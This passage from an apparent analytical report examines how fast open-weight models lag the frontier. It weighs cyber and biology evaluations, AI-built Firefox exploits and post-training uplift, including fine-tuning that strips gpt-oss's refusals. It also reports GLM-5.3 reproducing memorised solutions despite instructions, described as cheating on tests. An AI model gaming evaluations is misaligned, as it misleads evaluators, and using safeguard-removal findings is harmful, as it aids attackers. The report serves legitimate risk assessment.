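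Kimi K3.1 Pro came next. Moonshot put it on its paid API on 23 October and promised to publish the weights. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index and listed the model as the best open-weight one, with a note that nobody could download it yet. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*; PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). The model still led on Raschka's measure in early December.

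Tenures should run from the date people can download the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July but published its weights on 27 July, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Counting from the announcement would put the tenure off by a week or two, which is a big error when the typical tenure is two months.

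Individual developers replace their own models less often than first place changes hands. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November, then published its next four leading models after gaps of 82, 83, 98 and 100 days. A business that uses only Moonshot's models therefore gets an upgrade about every three months. First place changes hands more often because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and others are also competing for it.

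A release can also lose first place and remain close to the frontier. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, a release's share of it falls to 72% of its starting value after 58 days. The release may lose almost nothing in tests of what people prefer. The website Arena rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists late-November ratings of 1488 for Kimi K3, 1483 for its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 1527 for the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The difference between the two Kimi models is within the margin of error. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would choose Kimi K3's answer over Gemini's about 44% of the time.

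A new leading model may not replace the old one for every purpose. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The published version solves 81% of the problems in one hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version that Moonshot kept private. Someone who wanted a model for hacking couldn't assume the newest release was the best choice.

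### The same abilities for less money

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks over time, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, the price halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months, which is about as quickly as a fixed model's share of the frontier's time horizon has been halving.

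Four months after Kimi K3's weights came out, a much cheaper open-weight model matched it in Arena's votes on web development. In late November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had a rating of 1659 and K3 had 1658. V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.60 per million of output. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, which puts K3 at $3 and $15. V4.1 Flash therefore costs a twentieth as much per token as K3, or less. This comparison covers only one kind of work, and V4.1 Flash might use more tokens to do it.

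Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much cheaper models get through better methods, are open to dispute. *The Price of Progress* puts the gain at about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and counting only open models to exclude the effects of competition on prices. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing, but that figure comes from the company selling the model and measures the gain from one architecture, not an annual rate. Prices are also a noisy measure of efficiency. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index at about an eighth of the cost per task, so two models on sale the same day differed in cost by as much as prices typically fall in a year.

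Comparisons of training compute are noisier still. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 33 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 reached the same ECI with 4 trillion trillion. If algorithmic progress explained the whole difference, efficiency would be improving several thousandfold a year, which is absurd. DeepSeek may have used compute more efficiently, or concentrated on the abilities that benchmarks measure. A developer that distils a competitor's model also benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, a figure that is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

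The rate may also be changing. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power. Its very uncertain estimate is that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its own research. If that is right and other developers see similar gains, the cost of reaching a fixed capability could start falling faster than it did when researchers made these estimates.

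Most of these savings come from new models and do little for weights already released. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 TB. Holding them would take 49 top consumer graphics cards, each with about 32 GB of memory. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more processors, probably to serve many users efficiently, because far fewer can hold the model. A copy of its *Kimi K3* model page lists as compatible a Dell server whose eight Nvidia processors have more than 2 TB of memory in total. One such server is still far beyond the means of most individuals and small organisations.

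People with only a desktop machine get a capability later, when smaller models reach it. Epoch AI found that this takes a year or less. If that still holds, they should be able to run a model by mid-2027 that matches the best closed models of mid-2026. The finding predates the jump to models as large as Kimi K3, so the wait may now be longer. It may also be longer for tasks that require knowing many facts, because small models can store fewer of them.

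Cheaper computing helps people who keep using old weights. Many recent models give better answers if they spend more computation on each question. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. If an open-weight model behaves similarly, a user with a fixed budget can get better answers from the same weights each year as hardware prices fall.

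A release can become more important with age for users who are slow to get the hardware. An extension of Commey's model covers actors who can't use published weights until some time after the release. Suppose a small organisation needs a year to get suitable processors, and finds substitutes at the rate of 0.70 a year that Commey assumes for distributed defenders. The release adds nothing during that year. When the processors arrive, it adds half of its full value on average, because there is a 50% chance that the organisation still has no substitute. By then, if the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, the release's share of it has fallen to an eighth of its starting value.

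## Safety tests of open models in cyber and biology

A general benchmark can show roughly how many months a released model is behind the frontier, but not whether the model can break into a computer or help someone make a pathogen. Several organisations tested the hacking ability of the leading open-weight models of 2026 directly, and most of their estimates put those models four to seven months behind closed ones. For biology, there is one randomised laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, and a few weaker comparisons.

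### AISI's short tasks and simulated network

For its July 2026 study, AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. AISI started with 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. It grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten.

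Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it lagged them by four months. It matched them at every level of difficulty, though the top level has only eight tasks, too few for a precise comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

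The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

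AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two tests, but it slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters for an ageing release because better software around the model might help it keep a plan going but probably wouldn't supply a missing skill.

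The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts. An attacker could buy 71 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, but the extra runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls.

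AISI concludes that defenders have little time to prepare. It also thinks this time has shortened, because its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months. The two ranges overlap, and AISI hasn't published the older results in the same detail, so the evidence for a shrinking lag is weaker than the evidence for its current length.

The tests have flaws that bias the results in opposite directions. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the tests didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. A model that does well in them could fail against a company with a competent security team.

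### Why some testers find four months and others seven

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 independently that July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before. The cyber result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks, although the two organizations used different tests.

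CAISI combines its tests with a method that examiners developed for comparing students who have answered different questions. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ (theta) and each task j a difficulty δⱼ (delta), and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 4, so it solves the task 71% of the time.

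This method gives each model a single number for hacking as a whole, which can hide uneven skills. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner didn't intend. The model earns credit for each stage it completes, and its score is the percentage of the available credit it earned.

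| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was only four months behind the frontier but scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. This is possible because the model GLM-5.2 matched came out two months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026 and brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict when open models would make the same jumps.

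NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench. If the scores in the two assessments are comparable, Kimi K3's score was nearly two-thirds of the way from GLM-5.2's to Claude Opus 4.8's. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the assessment came out. GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for hacking for about six weeks, and anyone with enough servers to run Kimi K3 now had a better one.

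The next leader was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically for this through practice on cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

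Testers disagree more about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2. Barry puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. CAISI estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's figures suggest a gap similar to CAISI's, because GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview, which came out between four and five months before GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits unaided. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

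| Open model | Tester | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
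| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, reported by Kumari | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 4–5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 was almost three months further behind on a long network attack than on short tasks, even though the same institute ran both tests. GLM-5.3 was trained to find flaws, so it may be unusually strong at exploit development but more ordinary at the other skills a broad index covers. If so, Anthropic's result and Barry's could both be right.

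Results also depend on how testers score the same task. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's table but finished only 14% of its exploits in Anthropic's test. CAISI gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. Two models can score the same on one measure and very differently on the other if one often gets halfway and the other either finishes or fails early.

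Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer in cyber than overall. Epoch AI puts the general lag of open models at four months for 2026, which is shorter than its cyber lag for GLM-5.3, though most of the difference disappears if ties don't count as catching up.

Contamination is another possible cause. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on CAISI's private programming test and Mythos Preview scored 80.1, but their scores on a well-known public programming test were much closer, at 75.3 and 89.6. Both cyber tests in CAISI's table are public, so GLM-5.2's true lag might be a little longer than the four months reported. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found more direct evidence when GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite being told not to. Pogorelec (2026),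 in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in one test. A model that recalls the solution to an old flaw may be much less useful against a new one.

### What a model half a year behind can do

A model that lags by six months could be able to hack almost anything or nothing important. To find out which is closer to the truth, testers have to attack a realistic target. A team at Epoch AI used Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

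Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, including security fixes, some time before the fixed version reaches users. During this period, known as the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a flaw that most people's browsers still have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. It covered all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

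GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for every version, each costing about $1,000 in computing. If a user of the affected version had merely visited a web page containing the exploit, the page could have read files on their computer, including saved passwords. The model had 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12. Memorised answers can't explain this result, because Mozilla released these versions after Z.ai published the weights.

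The $1,000 does not include preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. It then spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. An amateur with $1,000 could not have just downloaded the model and repeated the result, but a criminal group that had already paid for the preparation could presumably have attacked later versions for the lower price.

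The Chrome failure isn't very reassuring. Ament and colleagues don't treat it as strong evidence that better instructions or a better open model would also fail. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known Chrome flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention. The task was easier because the researchers chose the flaws.

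Closed models could do this kind of work first. Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview 18 Firefox security fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's team needed only one successful attack per browser version and could choose among the available fixes. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users, while GLM-5.3 gave a similar ability to anyone who could rent the servers.

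For this use, the comparison of a lagging model to low-enriched uranium fails in its most basic sense. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's own index, but without any change to its weights it could already do serious damage to ordinary users, such as people running the previous week's version of Firefox.

Longer attacks still seem to be mostly beyond open models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. These experiments measure what a model can do with little or no human help. A skilled attacker could use a model for the steps it does well and take over when it gets stuck, so a model that stops at step 11 of 32 might still save them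 a lot of work.

The Firefox study also suggests how the danger from a release could decline. Each exploit works only until users install the next update. The ability to make new exploits lasts longer, because every set of fixes reveals new flaws. But the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 may therefore have become less dangerous to Firefox users that day, although its weights had not changed and no better model was involved.

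Mozilla and Google could reduce the danger further by shortening the patch gap. Both now update their browsers every week, which is still slow compared with an exploit that takes 12 to 48 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. If that worked, it would protect people who install updates against both old and new open models.

Someone could measure the decline by running GLM-5.3 against every new version of Firefox for a year. At $1,000 a version and one version a week, this would cost about $52,000, roughly half of what the original study spent on Firefox. It would give a measured half-life for one model release and one use.

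### Whether defenders used the time

Two releases in 2026 provide a rough check on AISI's idea that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If Anthropic is right that the two are about equally good at building exploits, defenders had between four and five months to prepare, near the lower end of AISI's range.

Some defenders used their head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked, and we can't tell from the number of flaws found how many its partners fixed or how many users had installed the fixes by August. In the Firefox study, GLM-5.3 was still compromising new versions of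 the browser in late October, six months after the head start began, which suggests that many flaws remained to be found.

Finding flaws early can also help attackers in the short term, because any fix that a defender publishes before shipping it may give them a clue to the flaw. Ament and colleagues mention this risk in connection with Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, but make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems.

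### Biology

None of the cyber results can be carried over to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. A model four months behind the frontier in hacking might be level with it in biology, or years behind. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so Z.ai could let its model practise on cyber tasks repeatedly, whereas checking a laboratory procedure takes people, equipment and often days. Developers can also leave material on one subject out of training, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

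*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from human participants. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. They registered their analysis plan in advance and mainly measured how many people completed the whole sequence.

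Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet (6.6%). There was no significant difference on this measure or on any single task.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would almost double the internet group's success rate. There were also hints of a benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers' pooled estimate is that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

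This is moderately good news about open-weight models that are no better than the ones in the trial. At the general lag of four to six months, open models should have reached that level by early 2026. But that lag may not hold for laboratory advice, and the trial doesn't cover the stronger models that developers published later that year. There seems to be no comparable trial of any 2026 model, open or closed.

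Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model directly with its closed model o3, which it had released in April and judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss did worse than o3 in biology, even after they had fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible. It was at most slightly better than other open-weight models.

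By that comparison, gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind in biology. The lag could have been much longer, because the researchers didn't look for an older closed model that gpt-oss matched. They were also testing their own employer's product, and they relied mainly on written questions. Those results should be read with caution, because in the laboratory trial, models that do very well on biology questions gave novices little measurable help with lab work.

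The 2026 evidence on open models is weaker still. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a model could do badly on this test of safeguards by giving long but useless advice.

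CAISI's general science tests did check the answers. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On science olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. GLM-5.2 was therefore close to the best closed model at answering science questions, although it scored less than half as high as that model on exploit development in the same assessment. Neither test covers dangerous laboratory work, and a test can no longer show much difference between models when several score above 90%.

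There is far less evidence on biology than on hacking. At least five organisations tested GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 on realistic attacks within a few months of release, and one of them built exploits for software that millions of people were using. No published experiment covered here measures whether any open-weight model of 2026 helps a novice in a biology laboratory, so there is no basis for estimating how long such a model would remain dangerous.

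## Experiments on improving weights after release

Testers measure a model with the training, software and computing power it has at the time. People who download the weights can later improve all three. If the improvements are large, an old release falls behind the frontier more slowly than expected from its original scores, and it may eventually succeed at a dangerous task that it failed in testing.

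Post-training changes a model's weights, while a better scaffold improves its performance without changing them. This software might divide a job among several copies of the model, run the code they write and record their progress. A user can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt.

### Gains measured in training compute

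In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure all these improvements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C and then improves it. If matching the improved performance without the improvement would take training computation C′, the gain is C′ / C.

In one example, researchers gave a model with 6 billion parameters a "verifier", a second model that picks the most promising of 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem. The smaller model then beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

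| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
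| A verifier | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed matched the effect of using more than five times the training computation, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. But they ran no experiments and mostly relied on one paper per method, written by researchers who had reasons to choose tests that favored their method. The equivalent increase in computation can also be large because extra training computation barely helps on a particular test. The human-feedback training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT matched the effect of more than 3,900 times the computation for following instructions, but did not improve results on many other language tests.

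Later work on hacking has had mixed results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, found almost no improvement from a large effort. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found a significant improvement using only eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. Its hypothetical attacker started with an agent that solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles on a single attempt. Revising the agent's instructions helped most, and even basic revisions could beat simply trying again.

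### More training on the same base

A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. When a developer updates a model without building a new base, the difference in scores between the two versions shows roughly how much post-training can add.

Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 in April. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* calls the newer model a point release with the same architecture, and cites Z.ai's claim that it beat GLM-5 by a wide margin on two tests of programming and computer use. Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.1*, reports a score of 58.4 on a test of real software problems, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai says that earlier models stopped finding improvements early, while GLM-5.1 keeps improving its work over hundreds of rounds. This might help with the long network attacks on which open models stalled in AISI's tests. However, these are the developer's own results, and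 two models with the same architecture weren't necessarily built on the same base model.

Moonshot's K2 series had a longer run of updates. Artificial Analysis notes that K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 all have a trillion parameters. Between November 2025 and April 2026, their ECI scores rose from 145.6 to 148.2 to 151.6, or 6 points in five and a half months. The frontier gains 6 to 7 points in that time, so Moonshot nearly kept pace without making its model larger. Some of the gain may come from extra computation per answer, because K2.6 uses significantly more tokens than K2.5.

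Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same architecture as Kimi K3 and more post-training. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for K3 on the same edition. When Artificial Analysis relaunched the index with more private tests, K3.1 Pro scored 46, which can't be compared with K3's 44 on the earlier edition. K3.1 Pro's score may have dropped because Moonshot's post-training suited the public tests, or just because the new tests are harder. Voters on Arena saw no clear difference between the two models, which suggests that the 11-point gain overstates what ordinary users would notice. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far post-training could improve K3's hacking.

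The clearest case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that both models use the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training". Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the release as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger base. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) points out that Z.ai's headline claim, a 50% improvement in coding, comes from an internal test. gmagazine gives results for other tests, including ExploitGym, which counts the exploitation tasks a model completes within a time limit.

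| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (working at a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 | not given |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 46.2 | 66.9 | not given |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

gmagazine is a weak source, but other evidence supports the hacking results. The model card says GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's performance on exploitation tests, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found an improvement of similar size. CAISI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 21.4, close to the 24.4 in the table.

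In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed at least 91 ExploitGym tasks that GLM-5.2 did not. Unless GLM-5.2 was refusing those tasks, post-training made the model able to do dangerous tasks it had previously failed. Anyone who compares lagging weights to low-enriched uranium needs to show this kind of improvement. Post-training helped far more than extra time did. GLM-5.2 completed only 10 more tasks when its time limit rose from two hours to six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, well over twice as many as GLM-5.2 completed in six.

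According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them also more than doubled, which the company had not intended. Someone who fine-tunes a released model to program better could therefore also make it better at hacking without meaning to.

### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

In November 2026 the Israeli security company A Security tested two open-weight and five closed models inside its own attack software, a four-agent scaffold. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each model followed up the same 100 leads in web applications built for the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each application had realistic defences and 14 planted flaws, and the company ran each model three times.

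DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across its three runs. With 14 flaws in an application, these rates correspond to 13 and 12 flaws, so the three best models differed by about one flaw. The result is better evidence that open models matched closed ones than that they outperformed them.

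A Security has a commercial interest in showing that its software gets excellent results from cheap models. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures leave out the cost of finding the leads and coordinating the agents. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic's, which are among the strongest at hacking. Every model used the same scaffold, so we can't tell how much the scaffold contributed.

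A Security's software may have helped the open models most by doing their planning. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept up with recent closed models on short tasks but fell behind on a long attack. A Security's software supplied the leads and divided up the work, so each agent's job was closer to a short task. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate work improved performance. But scaffolds don't always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from such improvements, and a scaffold that helps a weak model plan may let a strong one attempt something much harder.

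Repeated attempts work best when a computer can check the results. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a programming model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a model that was trained with 100 times as much computation but made a thousand attempts. Repetition helped gpt-oss less. Having several copies vote on the answers to biology questions made no difference. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live network the failures would probably set off alarms.

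### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could do a lot of post-training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods to remove the model's refusals and improve it at biology and hacking.

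Modifying the released model cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

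On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one and worse on the other three. Compared with other open models on these tests, it was level with Kimi K2 on one, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on another and clearly ahead on a third, where the unmodified gpt-oss was also ahead. On the fourth, it could not be distinguished from the other open models. On a separate group of tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing.

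Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same training, so the comparison favours gpt-oss. With it, R1 or Kimi K2 might have caught up. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk to what was already available, and it also means the study underestimates what attackers could already do with open-weight models.

The hacking results were much weaker. Training slightly improved the model's score on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Three other methods each added no more than four percentage points. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't improve its results. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up on good ideas too soon, and practising hacking puzzles didn't fix these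 general weaknesses.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. That conclusion covers only the methods OpenAI tried in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. A later attacker could improve on both.

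A year later, post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation tests. The breadth of the training may explain much of the difference from gpt-oss. OpenAI used 264 puzzles to train gpt-oss to hack. Z.ai built practice environments for a wide range of engineering and research jobs, with tasks resembling "real units of expert work", according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research. Such practice could plausibly teach a model to manage its time and persist with a good idea. But GLM-5.2 was a newer model, and the two companies may have spent very different amounts on training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

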